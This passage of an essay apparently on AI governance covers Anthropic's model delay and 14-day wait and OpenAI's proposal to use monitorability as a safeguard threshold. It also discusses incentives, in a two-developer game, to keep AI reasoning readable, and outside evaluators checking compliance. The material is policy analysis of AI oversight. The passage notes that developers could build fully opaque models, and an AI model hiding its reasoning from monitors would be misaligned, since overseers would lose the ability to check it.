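Eight days later, Anthropic and OpenAI both called for limits on AI development. Anthropic delayed its next model and introduced an experimental 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. As Business Standard describes them, neither measure concerns readable reasoning. The delay might give researchers more time to work on monitoring, but Anthropic could follow both measures while building a fully opaque model.

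Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence, with more safeguards at each threshold. OpenAI suggests using monitorability as one of the measures for deciding when a model needs those safeguards. If models that were hard to monitor faced stricter conditions, developers would have a reason to keep reasoning readable, but OpenAI hasn't yet set a numerical standard for this.

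OpenAI also wants common standards so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out to faster rivals. In the two-developer game, such standards would ensure that a developer that kept text never ended up with −1. No such standard exists yet, and outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic observes its 14-day wait. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would be best placed to check. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has agreed to allow at least some form of this. If those evaluators could question the engineers who design the models, they could also check depth.
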